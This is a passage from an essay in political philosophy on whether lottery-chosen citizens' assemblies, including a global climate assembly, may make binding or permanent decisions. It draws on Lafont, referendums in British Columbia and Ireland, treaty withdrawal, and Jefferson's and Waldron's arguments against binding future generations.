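Lafont's concession about the first citizen matters more than she allows, because it makes blind deference partly a factual question of how often a panel's decisions would match a person's informed views. If a long series of well-run panels matched those views more often than parliament did, a citizen who knew this record would not be deferring blindly by Lafont's definition. No such record exists, because panels have almost never had the power to decide.

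### Consent and the division of labour

Citizens could also agree in advance to let assemblies decide. Mansbridge points out that democracies already put supreme courts and central banks beyond the public's immediate control. For now she would keep nearly all mini-publics advisory, since there is too little experience with them. But she sees nothing undemocratic in giving some of them binding power later, as long as citizens can monitor them and take the power back.

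Lafont argues that people who consent to defer to an assembly do so freely, but just as blindly as if they had not consented. If consent were enough for democracy, she says, people who had authorized a dictator would be living in one as long as they could change their minds later. The comparison is a little unfair to Mansbridge, since a dictator decides everything and controls the police, while an assembly that decides one question would leave the rest of self-government alone. But it does show that consenting to an arrangement is different from taking part in its decisions.

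A different reply starts from the fact that nobody has time to master every issue. The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose a society's aims and experts work out the means. Lafont mostly agrees but adds that citizens must also monitor the means, because an efficient policy can still violate someone's rights. A binding assembly is hard to fit into this scheme, because its members are not experts on means and the public has not chosen them for their aims.

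Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, puts a similar dilemma to the political theorist Hubertus Buchstein, who would let panels make binding decisions where politicians have a conflict of interest, such as over election rules. If the decision doesn't need to match what citizens want, she argues, a few specialists could make it faster and more cheaply. If it does, educating a panel while everyone else stays uninformed won't achieve that. This overlooks the panel's independence. Specialists in electoral systems may have ties to a party, while people chosen by lottery mostly don't, and that can justify the extra time and expense even if it gives the panel no mandate.

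Christiano (2020), in *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, considers Lafont's arguments against rule by lottery good but insufficient to show why we should not adopt it. He says something must also be done about the problems that attract people to lotteries. Lafont (2020), in *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts*, replies that the worries behind such proposals are either populist or epistocratic (based on the belief that those who know most should rule). She regards both as anti-democratic in origin and thinks they should be criticized rather than accommodated.

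That conclusion is hasty. Guerrero's complaint that rich interests capture legislatures isn't populist in any sinister sense, nor does it call for rule by the wise. Lafont herself writes that party officials have stronger incentives to please a wealthy minority than to respond to citizens. The more accurate this is, the less reason a poor voter has to expect parliament to decide as she would.

### Members whom nobody can vote out

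Voters can remove a legislator who ignores them, but they can't vote out assembly members chosen by lottery, and the assembly has usually disbanded by the time anyone objects to its decision. Lafont describes elected institutions as relying on accountability and lottery-based ones as relying on deference. There is evidence that members feel answerable to each other, but in her view this improves the discussion without tying the result to what anyone outside the assembly wants.

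She also doubts that assemblies with binding powers would behave as well as past ones, nearly all of which only gave advice. She cites the political scientists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnik, who warn against giving decisive votes and public deference to members who are not accountable. A single member of a 105-seat assembly could swing a close decision, so a company with billions at stake would have good reason to find out who the members were and what they needed. It would have much less reason to do so if the assembly were only advisory.

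Lafont developed the criticism with Nadia Urbinati, a political theorist at Columbia University, in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), a book-length case against replacing elections with lotteries. Lafont's earlier book had criticized Urbinati as one of several theorists who hold that political disagreement cannot be reasonably overcome. In *Democracy Disfigured* (2014), Urbinati had described representative democracy as combining the formal power of the vote with the informal power of public opinion. On that description, a legislature chosen by lottery would leave people free to complain but would take away the vote that gives politicians a reason to listen. So people who think that majorities simply have to settle disagreements can object to members who can't be voted out without accepting Lafont's demanding idea of justification.

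Defenders answer that elections are only one form of accountability. Athens made its lottery-chosen magistrates account for their conduct at the end of their terms, and the popular assembly could remove them before that. A modern assembly could meet in public and report to outsiders as it worked, and its members could be prosecuted for corruption. These rules would be sensible for any assembly with power and would deter bribery and laziness, but outsiders still could not remove honest members whose values they reject.

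This objection applies less broadly to a single global assembly than to Guerrero's lottery-chosen legislature. National elections would continue as before, and voters would lose leverage only over the question the assembly decided, though that loss would be permanent if the decision were.

Lafont has two further objections to rule by many separate panels. Someone has to choose their questions, and that choice is a political power that needs democratic control. The panels may also contradict each other, with one cutting taxes while another expands services, whereas parties have to fit such promises into one programme, at least in principle. A one-off assembly avoids such contradictions at first, but a permanent ban it adopted would limit every later decision about energy, medicine or defence that involved the banned technology.

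### What assemblies may do

Lafont would still like to see many more citizens' assemblies, and she describes several uses for them that strengthen the public's own judgment.

A group that is losing a public argument can use an assembly to contest the prevailing view. If a representative sample comes to agree with the group after hearing the evidence, the majority has a reason to reconsider. Assemblies can also help citizens keep watch on their governments, by showing where policy departs from what informed people want or by preparing voters for a referendum. On new questions, where most people have no opinion yet, an assembly can work out which facts and arguments matter before interest groups frame the debate. This anticipatory use particularly suits a global assembly on an unfamiliar technology.

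Lafont even accepts that an assembly may have some power to decide. Ronald van Crombrugge has proposed assemblies that citizens would initiate and that would have to approve a proposal before it went to parliament. The Flemish parliament voted down a bill for such assemblies. Lafont supports the idea, although these assemblies could stop a proposal, because the public would choose the topics and parliament would still make the law. She opposes giving an assembly power over the state that bypasses the public.

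She also objects to voters with no opinion of their own following an assembly's recommendation at a referendum. Suppose 65% would have supported the proposal anyway, and voters who trust the assembly raise this to 80%. The result would suggest more public conviction than there is, and opponents would find it much harder to continue their opposition.

Lafont argues more broadly that bypassing the public doesn't protect even good policies. The philosopher Philip Pettit once proposed that a commission including ordinary citizens should control criminal sentencing, because elected politicians can exploit a single horrific crime to demand harsher punishment. Lafont replies that the death penalty stays abolished in Europe because most Europeans have made up their minds against it. In her view, a commission would only postpone the public argument and leave the policy open to attack in the meantime.

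A decision can come before public agreement and perhaps help to create it. Most French people still favoured the death penalty when parliament abolished it in 1981, and opinion shifted later. But French voters had just elected a president who openly opposed executions, and they could later have replaced him.

### When nobody can reopen the question

Lafont's remedy for a bad decision is to contest it. She does not claim that the public will ever reach a final consensus. She insists that institutions must let people open and reopen any question, and this is how she justifies letting a law stand when some people reject it. People who lose in court can use the judges' reasons in the next case, and a minority that keeps arguing may become a majority.

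A permanent decision takes away most of this. If the losers are right about an irreversible release of modified insects, the reasons they collect cannot undo it. An entrenched rule is less severe if it allows amendment, because opponents can still campaign and may eventually win the special majority they need.

Permanence also weakens the replies to Lafont. Mansbridge would accept binding assemblies provided the public can revoke their power, but revoking it after an irreversible decision would not undo the decision. Goodin's first citizen accepts majority rule because she gets her way most often under it. That makes sense over many decisions, since someone who expects to agree with 15 out of 20 can put up with the other five. But Lafont remarks that people care less about how often they win than about what is at stake when they lose, and nothing later would make up for losing on a permanent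 question of great importance.

So the objection becomes stronger, but also less specific to assemblies, since an elected parliament that makes an irreversible decision takes away the same remedy. Lafont makes no exception for future generations either. Buchstein suggests that members chosen by lottery might look after future generations better than politicians do. Lafont answers that giving the task to a special body relieves current citizens of their responsibility. In Lafont's view, citizens should consider future people in their own decisions, and institutions should help them do so.

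Opponents could instead contest a permanent commitment before it is made. An assembly might publish a draft and its reasons, and governments might wait ten years while opponents tried to refute it. By Lafont's reasoning, this would be far better than a sudden vote. But if the proposal survived, its authority would come mostly from the decade of public argument, with the assembly as the adviser that started it. This process is also slow. Lafont has good grounds for denying that urgency gives an assembly a mandate, but she says less about who should act when waiting would also have irreversible effects.

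### Parliaments, courts and treaties

Elected parliaments mostly pass Lafont's test, though not by much. This matters because a test that every existing government failed would be of little use for judging assemblies. A voter can choose a party whose programme resembles her own views, which gives her some reason to expect that she will agree with its decisions, and she can vote against it next time. If her party loses, she has to live under laws made by people she opposed, but she can campaign to repeal them or challenge them in court. When parliament makes an irreversible decision, she at least had a vote beforehand, unlike someone outside a global assembly, but neither of them has a remedy afterwards.

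Courts are a harder case for Lafont, because judges are usually unelected and can overrule a parliament, yet she defends their power to do so. Critics see a double standard. She answers that an institution should be judged by what it does for public debate as a whole, and she values constitutional courts because a small minority can use them to force everyone else to give reasons. That is a fair distinction, but an assembly could be designed to do the same by hearing challenges from citizens and publishing reasons that others could later contest. If her defence of courts succeeds, it is hard to see why such an assembly should fail the same test merely because its members were chosen by lottery. Like the courts on her account, it could not claim the power to end the argument for good.

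Lafont's 2020 book dealt mainly with states, so applying her standard to the world takes some extrapolation. She treats the all-affected principle as a rule of justice, which obliges us to regulate our dealings with everyone we can't avoid affecting. For democracy she uses a separate principle, that everyone subject to a regulation should be able to see themselves as its author. A permanent global ban would apply to everyone on earth, so everyone should be able to see themselves as its author. She supports international human rights courts because she thinks violations anywhere are everyone's concern, and she approves of the European Court of Human Rights for leaving countries some room to interpret rights differently. She is much more critical of international arbitration, which large companies use to escape public scrutiny.

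Some treaties would meet this standard better than others. When an elected government negotiates a treaty and an elected parliament approves it, citizens have roughly the control they have over domestic law, though it is weaker because parliament usually receives a finished text. When a dictatorship signs, its subjects have no more reason than the coin-tossing voter to expect the treaty to match their values. A right to withdraw is little help to people who can't change their government. By this standard, much of existing international law requires billions of people to defer blindly.

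"Advise but not bind" is a less satisfactory answer for the world than for a single country. In Ireland, an assembly advises a parliament that the Irish can vote out. A global assembly would advise governments in general, and many of the people it resembled would have no more control over those governments than over the assembly. This doesn't give the assembly the right to bind them.

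## The view that an assembly binds only with a ratifying vote or the consent of states

An assembly's lack of authority matters less if it only writes a proposal that the people affected, or their governments, can accept or reject. Constitution-makers have worked this way for centuries. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 had instructions to revise the existing agreement among the American states, but they wrote a new constitution instead. James Madison defended them in *The Federalist* by arguing that their text would be "of no more consequence than the paper on which it is written" unless the people they were addressing approved it. State conventions then debated it. It took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, and only among those that had.

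Supporters of this view can agree with Fishkin that a well-run assembly shows what people would think after study, and with Lafont that this doesn't oblige anyone to obey. They distinguish drafting, which takes time, evidence and a group small enough to negotiate wording, from authorizing, which requires the consent of the people who will live with the result, no matter how much the assembly has studied.

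A ratifying referendum gives people outside the assembly a vote on the question itself, which a binding assembly would not. It also gives opponents a campaign in which to reach those voters, and gives assembly members a reason to write a proposal the voters could accept. Some voters will still follow the assembly without thinking, which Lafont objects to, but those who distrust it can vote no, and often have.

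### Assemblies that went to a referendum

The clearest test of this view comes from British Columbia. In the 1996 provincial election, the party with the second-most votes won a majority of seats, and in 2001 the winning party took 77 of 79 seats with 58% of the vote. The new government then convened a citizens' assembly on the voting system. Its 160 members were a man and a woman from each district and two Indigenous members, and they spent most of 2004 on the question. They voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, under which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several representatives.

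The government put that proposal to the voters without changing it. To pass, it needed 60% of the provincial vote and a majority in at least 60% of the districts. In May 2005 it won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7% of the provincial vote. The government tried again in 2009 under the same rules, with public money for both campaigns and a map of the new districts, and support dropped to 39%. Voters may have learned more about the system, opponents may have organized better, or memories of the lopsided elections may have faded. If the proposal had passed in 2005, it would have become an election law that a later legislature could repeal, although repealing it without another referendum would have been politically dangerous.

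In Ireland, parliament sets up citizens' assemblies, but only voters can amend the constitution, by simple majority in a referendum. The Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 had 66 citizens chosen by lottery, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2013, 79% of its members backed marriage for same-sex couples, and 62% of voters approved it in May 2015. On the same day, 73% of voters rejected lowering the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21. The Convention had voted 50% to 47% in favor of lowering it.

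The next Irish assembly had 99 members chosen by lottery and a judge as chair. In 2017, 64% of them voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee reviewed the report and settled on a limit of 12 weeks. In May 2018, 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban, which allowed parliament to pass the law.

An assembly on gender equality recommended protecting families that are not based on marriage and replacing a clause about women's "life within the home" with a duty on the state to support care. In referendums in March 2024, voters rejected the amendment on families by 68% to 32% and the one on care by 74% to 26%. But the government had written its own text. The assembly wanted the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care at home and in the wider community, while the government's amendment said only that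 the state would "strive" to support care within families. Some campaigners for carers and disabled people opposed the care amendment as too weak. We therefore can't tell from the result whether voters would have accepted what the assembly proposed.

Ontario copied British Columbia's method a few years later, with a 103-member assembly that recommended a mixed system of proportional representation. Among the Canadian and Irish proposals below, agreement inside the assembly predicted the public vote poorly.

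| Proposal | Support in the assembly | Support in the referendum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British Columbia, single transferable vote | 95% | 57.7% in 2005, 39% in 2009 |
| Ontario, mixed proportional system | 92% | About 37% in 2007 |
| Ireland, same-sex marriage | 79% | 62% in 2015 |
| Ireland, lower age for presidential candidates | 50% | 27% in 2015 |
| Ireland, abortion | 64% for access without restriction as to reasons | 66% in 2018 for removing the ban |

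The two most united assemblies both lost their referendums, though each was more united than the global assembly of 2026 is known to have been. All of the global assembly's calls had at least 85% support. The losses don't show that the Canadian members were wrong. A defender of binding assemblies could say that the results reflected voters' ignorance, since most voters had not spent a year studying electoral systems. But the same gap in knowledge makes it hard to claim that a near-unanimous assembly speaks for the public as it is, which would have to live under the result.

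### Assemblies that answered to politicians

Mongolia's 2017 law on amending the constitution provides for consulting randomly selected citizens before parliament votes. In April 2017, 669 of them gathered in the parliament building for a two-day deliberative poll. Support for one proposal, a second chamber of parliament, fell from 61% to 30% during the poll, and it was not among the amendments that parliament passed in 2019. Those amendments, which needed the votes of three-quarters of all members of parliament, strengthened the prime minister and limited future presidents to a single six-year term.

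Mongolian legislators must listen to deliberative polls, but they make the decision and can later change it. In 2023, after another poll, they amended the constitution again to enlarge parliament from 76 to 126 seats. The system makes it embarrassing for politicians to push through something that informed citizens have just turned against. It is much less effective at making them do something they don't want to do, because a poll doesn't produce its own proposal that could be put to a vote.

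France shows what can happen when an assembly relies on a leader's promise. President Emmanuel Macron convened a climate convention of 150 citizens after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over fuel taxes. He promised to submit its proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly through regulations. The convention produced 149 proposals in 2020, and Democracy Without Borders notes that several are now law. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on large dividends and a lower motorway speed limit.

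The government and parliament weakened many other proposals. For example, members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, and the climate law of 2021 set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. They had also proposed adding climate protection to the first article of the constitution. A referendum required both chambers to agree on identical wording, and the government dropped the amendment when they didn't.

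Macron had promised more than he could deliver, since a French president can't commit parliament to pass a bill. Parliament can also easily repeal the ordinary laws that came out of the convention. In 2025 the National Assembly voted to abolish low-emission traffic zones, which the 2021 law had required in every large urban area.

### Between the draft and the vote

In all four countries, a government or parliament had some control over what happened between the assembly's recommendation and the final decision. British Columbia's government did not change the text but set the threshold that defeated it. Ireland's government rewrote the wording and decided which proposals would get a vote. It promised a referendum on the Constitutional Convention's recommendation to lower the voting age, then dropped the plan.

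This matters because a proposal can claim authority from both the assembly and the public only if both approved the same thing. Of the assemblies above, only the Canadian ones clearly had their own proposals put to voters, and those proposals lost. A stricter design would send an assembly's text to the voters automatically, with a threshold set before anyone knew what the proposal was. Politicians would give up a good deal of power by agreeing to this, which may explain why it is so rare.

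These cases also offer little evidence about permanent commitments, because every result could later be changed. Irish voters added an abortion ban to the constitution in 1983 with 67% support and removed it in 2018 with 66%. Nobody younger than 52 in 2018 had been old enough to vote in 1983. If the ban had been impossible to repeal, the large majority that passed it would have been a poor justification for enforcing it in 2018.

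Support for the voting system in British Columbia fell by about 19 points in four years, so even a short wait can reveal that a majority is fragile. Sweden guards against this by normally requiring its parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. A permanent commitment could similarly require two referendums several years apart, each with a special majority. This would take time, and some decisions can't wait, but if the public won't approve a commitment twice, it probably shouldn't be made irreversible.

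### Who could ratify for the world

British Columbia already had an electorate when it set up its citizens' assembly. Everyone knew who could vote, and hardly anyone disputed that those voters could choose the province's election rules. A global assembly would need a ratifier with comparable standing, and there are four plausible candidates.

Parallel national referendums would come closest to asking everybody. They have worked on a small scale. In May 1998 voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland approved the Good Friday peace agreement on the same day, with 71% and 94% in favour. The European Union's proposed constitutional treaty failed because every member state had to ratify it. In 2005 Spanish voters approved it with 77%, but then 55% of French voters and 62% of Dutch voters rejected it. Governments moved much of its content into a new treaty, which most of them ratified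 through parliament. Ireland held a referendum, in which 53% voted no, and a second one the following year, in which 67% voted yes.

Ireland had obtained assurances between the two votes, so the second wasn't simply a demand that voters change their answer. But proposers who may keep holding votes until one passes have the same advantage that repeated panels would give a persistent minority.

Somebody would also have to decide how to combine the national results. Requiring every country to agree would give each one a veto, and almost nothing would pass. Suppose a proposal had a 90% chance of winning in each of the 193 member states of the United Nations, and the results were independent. Its chance of winning everywhere would be about one in 700 million. At 99% in each country, it would be about 14%. Real results would tend to move together, so these figures are too pessimistic.

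Counting all votes in a single total would remove the vetoes, but India and China have about 35% of the world's people, so small countries could expect the largest ones to decide the result. Australia and Switzerland deal with a milder version of this problem by requiring a majority of voters overall and majorities in most of their states or cantons. A global vote could use the same rule, but it would still bind countries that voted no. Unlike the Australian state of Tasmania, those countries have never agreed to be a minority within a larger electorate.

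Many governments would not hold an honest ratifying vote. In 2020, Russian officials reported 78% support for constitutional changes that allowed Vladimir Putin to stay in office, after a campaign in which opponents had little chance to make their case. The United States has never held a national referendum. A worldwide vote would therefore leave out many people, and people would disagree strongly over which national results to count.

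A vote in the UN General Assembly would be far easier to organize. The General Assembly gives each member state one vote, and important questions need two-thirds of those voting, or 129 states if all take part. The 129 least populous members contain only around 8% of the world's people, so a two-thirds majority of states need not represent a majority of humanity. The result would also ordinarily be a recommendation, so an advisory global assembly's proposal would still not bind states. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a declaration calling on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it and went on allowing research with cloned embryos.

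The Security Council can bind every UN member. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But such a decision needs the votes of only nine of the Council's 15 members, as long as none of the five permanent members vetoes it. Relying on the Council would therefore solve the problem of enforcement but make the problem of consent much worse.

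A second global assembly could catch some of the first one's errors, as successive panels would, and organizers could recruit it without any government's permission. But it could not consent for people outside it, who would be no more involved than before. Even a much larger second body would leave out almost everyone. If a million people confirmed a decision, there would be about 8,300 people who took no part for each one who did.

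### Treaties and the right to leave

Governments normally make commitments to each other through treaties. Negotiators agree on a text, and each state then decides whether to ratify it, often after a vote in parliament. A global assembly could write the first draft. On some subjects, almost every country can join. For example, every UN member has ratified the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

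As a rule, a treaty binds only states that have consented to it. This respects states' choices, but treaties are rather poor at making commitments permanent. The Biological Weapons Convention is "of unlimited duration", yet a member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members extended indefinitely in 1995, has a similar clause, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, each time because a new president had taken office.

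Some treaties are harder to leave. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no withdrawal clause, and when North Korea tried to leave it in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that it could do so only if all the other parties agreed. This fits the general rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. If a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, a state may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. So governments could permanently ban some technology through a treaty that no state could leave on its own. But a state may not comply with a treaty it can't leave. North Korea is still a party to the Covenant, and its citizens have little freedom of speech. The parties to any treaty can also end it if they all agree.

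International lawyers also recognize a few rules that no treaty may override, such as the bans on slavery and genocide. These are probably the nearest thing to permanent global law, though a later rule of the same rank could in theory modify them. States came to accept them as binding over a long period, not through a vote of any assembly or conference.

The right to refuse or leave a treaty protects a country much better against some commitments than others. It works well against a ban, since a state that stays outside keeps its freedom, though this leaves everyone else poorly protected because that state may do what the others have banned. The right hardly protects a country against a physical act, such as releasing insects that carry a gene drive. A state that never signed will still get the insects if they fly across the border, and a state that signed and changed its mind can't send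 them back. State consent is therefore a reasonable test for who should be bound by a rule but a poor test for who may impose an irreversible change, which needs the consent of the people it will reach.

A government's consent may also not reflect the consent of its people. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that rates political systems, estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. That figure includes India, which V-Dem classifies as an autocracy that holds elections but many other observers would call a flawed democracy. If India were counted as a democracy, the figure would be about 54%. On either count, a treaty ratified by every state would depend, for more than half of humanity, on the consent of governments they could not freely replace.

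Defenders of treaties can reply that we accept treaties signed by unelected governments. Few people think the Montreal Protocol lacks authority in China because the Chinese government signed it without asking its citizens. This is a good reply for a treaty that prevents obvious harm and that a later government could leave, but it is weaker for a permanent decision, because a people that later won the right to choose its government would still be bound by what its former rulers decided.

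### What governments did with the global assemblies' work

Neither global assembly has tested this view properly, because nobody with the power to ratify had agreed to vote on what the members wrote. According to Curato and colleagues, the 2021 assembly had no agreed route for getting its declaration to decision-makers, so the organizers had to look for allies and publicity. On their website, they described an assembly meant to influence the COP26 conference, and in a press pack they set the goal of a "profound and positive impact on global climate decision-making" within three years. A year later, they called it a pilot that had shown such an assembly was possible. The evaluators found its clearest effects in media coverage and in the members' lives.

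In a session on 16 November 2021, just after COP26 had ended, members had to compare the conference's results with their declaration, although no government had to study the declaration.

Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Global Assembly’s influence*, report that earlier studies generally judged the Global Assembly's impact to be "limited". They argue that a global assembly, unlike a national one, faces the difficulty of having no central authority to pass a law or carry it out. They also warn against linking an assembly too closely to the institutions it is supposed to influence. An assembly that depends on an institution may avoid saying anything the institution doesn't want to hear, though one with no link is easy to ignore.

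If members know that governments must approve their text, they may write whatever governments are likely to accept, and the assembly then adds little. British Columbia's citizens' assembly avoided this problem because its proposal went to voters for approval instead of the legislature. A global assembly that reports to states doesn't have that option.

The organizers did secure a better connection for the second assembly. On 20 November 2025, the Brazilian presidency of COP30 launched the Citizens' Track, which was to link local community assemblies to a permanent global one. In the press release *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (PR Newswire, 2025), the Iswe Foundation promised citizens "a direct, formal role in shaping international climate policy". The first cycle was to involve more than 100,000 people in 30 countries, and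 the organizers hoped to reach a million by 2028. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI* is a campaign for a similar arrangement in AI governance.

"Formal" overstated it, since the launch took place at an event of the Action Agenda, the part of the climate conference devoted to voluntary initiatives, which runs alongside the negotiations. A Brazilian official confirmed there that the findings would go to the mid-year climate talks in Bonn. *People in the Lead*, the Global Citizens' Assembly's notice for the launch, also mentioned an invitation to report back at COP31. Such an invitation gives an assembly a hearing but doesn't oblige any government to answer. Conference presidencies also change every year, so the next host may have other priorities.

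The next host was Turkey, which shared the work with Australia. In a letter to governments after the Bonn talks, the COP31 Presidency (2026) made food security one of ten priority themes. The letter's passage on food covered climate-resilient farming and better management of water and land, but left out the food assembly's more contentious demands, which concerned farm subsidies and industrial animal farming. The presidency also stressed that its targets were not meant to create new obligations for any country.

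The calls got some attention outside the negotiations. Corganisers (2026), a British group that promotes neighbourhood assemblies, reports that the calls were on show at London Climate Action Week. The organizers had hoped for more, and in Global Citizens' Assembly's *COP30* (2025) they described a path to Antalya, the Turkish city that hosted COP31, on which citizens would "help shape the decisions the world will take in 2026".

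The assembly had few such decisions to shape. COP31 ended on 22 November 2026, almost two days late, without agreement on its main political text. *After Antalya* (Rekers and Rekers, 2026) explains that the final draft had dropped all mention of fossil fuels after oil-producing states objected. The European Union, Panama and several small island states refused to accept the draft, and Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) counted at least 32 countries that rejected it. The separate negotiations on agriculture and food security, where the assembly's work would have fitted best, broke down for the second year in a row and will have to resume in 2027.

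The formal food talks produced nothing that could have given the 22 calls any force. Advocates of food reform did welcome a reference to agroecology, or farming that works with natural processes, in a decision about helping workers through the move to clean energy. But agroecology had supporters at the climate talks long before the assembly met, so it is hard to credit the members with the reference. In his own account of the assembly, Wilson names no government that has promised to carry out a call. He writes that whether governments listen "is up to them", as one would expect with an advisory body.

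The collapse in Antalya also shows that a handful of states could block the assembly's proposals if the climate conference had to ratify them. The conference's members have never agreed on a rule for voting on major decisions, so almost 200 governments have to reach consensus, and observers can neither vote nor negotiate. The assembly's most popular call could have failed this way even if every assembly member had supported it.

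Letting a few governments block a decision is a bad way to make ordinary climate policy, because delay itself does irreversible damage. The rule looks more defensible for a deliberate, irreversible act that would affect every country. Governments' consent would not make an assembly's proposal the will of humanity, since many governments are undemocratic, but requiring it would at least mean that no state had such an act forced on it over its government's objection.

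## The view that nobody alive may settle a matter for good

A ratifying vote leaves out everyone born after it, however many people take part. Critics of permanence itself would let assemblies, parliaments or voters make rules, as long as the people who later live under them can change them.

### The earth belongs to the living

The best-known version is Thomas Jefferson's letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789. Jefferson thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy its produce while they are alive. He argued that a man's claim to his land ends when he dies, and that his creditor can then take it only because the surviving society has a law that allows it. But when a whole generation dies, no larger society remains to enforce its wishes, so it has no more authority over the next generation than one independent country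 has over another.

Jefferson used a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon to work out how long a generation's decisions last. He calculated that half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every law and constitution expires then, because most of the adults who could have agreed to it are dead. Enforcing it any longer, he wrote, would be "an act of force, and not of right". People live longer now, and the same calculation for the world's present adults gives a little over 30 years.

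Jefferson's 19-year rule only limits the problem, because someone who turned 21 the day after a vote could live under the result for 19 years without having had a say. He also rejected the alternative of letting laws stand until somebody repeals them. That would be good enough if majorities always got their way, he wrote, but factions and bribery often stop them. Under a permanent clause, later majorities would not even have the option of repeal.

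Thomas Paine thought it was enough for the living to be able to repeal old laws. In *Rights of Man* (1791), he attacked an English parliament for promising that its "heirs and posterities" would obey the crown for ever, and he called the wish to govern from beyond the grave ridiculous and insolent. But he thought an old law could remain in force because the living consented to it by not repealing it.

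Madison's reply to Jefferson in February 1790 relied on the same idea of tacit assent. If silence never counted as agreement, he argued, people born into a society would not even be bound by majority rule, since they had never voted for it. He also feared that expiring constitutions would create factions and might leave a country with no government. And he thought some obligations ought to outlast the people who made them, because the living benefit from improvements the dead made, and a debt that pays for repelling a conquest helps people for generations. In his view, fairness required only that later generations receive at least as much as they owe.

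Madison was probably right about ordinary constitutions, and no country has adopted Jefferson's 19-year limit for its whole body of law. But Madison's argument from tacit assent works poorly for permanent commitments, because silence can count as assent only if objecting might change something. His test that the burdens left to later generations not exceed the benefits has a similar weakness, because the generation that makes the commitment also decides what counts as a benefit and how much it is worth. Madison himself hoped that Jefferson's principle would be a "salutary curb" on people who impose unjust or unnecessary burdens on their successors.

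### People on no list

The argument can also start from sampling. Under the all-affected principle, everyone who will ever live under a permanent commitment should have a say in it. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, Tyler John and William MacAskill expect future people to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. At about 130 million births a year, the next thousand years would add 130 billion people. In a 100-seat assembly drawn proportionally from them and the living, the living would hold six seats. Over 200,000 years at the same birth rate, the living would average one seat in every 31 such assemblies.

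No lottery can produce an assembly that represents future people. Statisticians can correct for people who are hard to reach by giving more weight to those they find, so that someone who had one chance in 1,000 of selection counts as 1,000 people. But weighting can't correct for people who had no chance of selection, because none of them are in the sample. Future people also differ from a group that organizers failed to contact, because the decision may affect who will exist. A permanent change in how people have children, for example, would alter which children are born, so the population that the assembly should represent would depend on how its members vote.

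This objection makes more sense as a claim that each generation should be able to decide for itself than as a claim that decisions are invalid when people they affect are absent. Nearly every law has some effect on people not yet born, so the second claim would prevent governments from doing anything. Future people don't need seats in this year's assembly if they will be able to decide for themselves later, but a permanent commitment takes that ability away.

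### Ulysses and his crew

A common defence of fixed rules compares a constitution to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without swimming to his death. The social theorist Jon Elster made the comparison famous. His book *Ulysses Unbound* notes that many writers see constitutions as precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices to avoid a foreseeable mistake. Spinoza drew the analogy centuries earlier, citing the kings of Persia, who could not repeal their own laws. His source was the sixth chapter of Daniel, which illustrates a danger of such laws. Officials trick the king into signing an irrevocable decree, and he then has to throw Daniel to the lions against his wishes.

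The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects the comparison with Ulysses. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, he starts from the principle that everyone in a society has a right to take part, on equal terms, in settling its disagreements. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out what follows for precommitment. Ulysses is calm when he gives the order and knows he will be out of his mind later, whereas a society that changes its view over 20 years has usually not gone mad. Different people hold the majority opinion, or the same people have thought again, and there is no reason to call the earlier opinion the society's real one. To guard against a passing panic, Waldron would require a delay before the vote takes effect.

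Assemblies chosen by lottery are especially vulnerable to this objection. If organizers recruit one in 2030 and another in 2050 in the same way, and give both the same amount of time, the second can make every claim the first can, including that it mirrors humanity and has studied the evidence. The second will also have 20 more years of evidence, so the first assembly's only advantage is that it met earlier.

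A ratifying referendum doesn't remove the difficulty. González-Ricoy's *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (2013) describes Waldron's point that a people can adopt an undemocratic policy by a democratic vote without making the policy democratic. If a country voted to abolish elections, for example, later citizens would live without democracy even though the vote itself had been democratic.

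Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, has a better defence of fixed rules. In his 1988 essay *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, he asks how consent can justify a constitution that pre-empts later consent. As Kis explains the argument, individuals can't decide anything together until they agree on who votes and what counts as winning. If every vote could also reopen those rules, the losers would always challenge them. So people who fix the rules for their successors enable those successors to act as a group.

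Waldron answers that choosing a procedure is different from binding people in advance, since it leaves all outcomes open. Kis, a Hungarian philosopher, thinks procedures matter more than that because some are more likely than others to reach correct decisions, so even perfectly calm people can have reason to commit themselves to one. But he adds that whoever hands power to others in this way has to keep adequate control over them.

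Holmes is persuasive about procedures, but his argument doesn't extend to a permanent ban on a technology, because the ban would settle a question that later people might want to decide through those procedures. Even the rules he defends only need to be hard to change. Ulysses told his crew to untie him once they had passed the island, so his commitment was temporary. Elster himself later came to doubt the analogy, because constitution-makers are often trying to bind other people.

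### When waiting also decides

The objection to permanence is hard to apply when every option has permanent effects. A government that delays cutting emissions commits later generations to centuries of higher seas, which they haven't agreed to either. Critics of permanence can reasonably ask the living to choose the option that leaves later generations the most freedom to choose differently.

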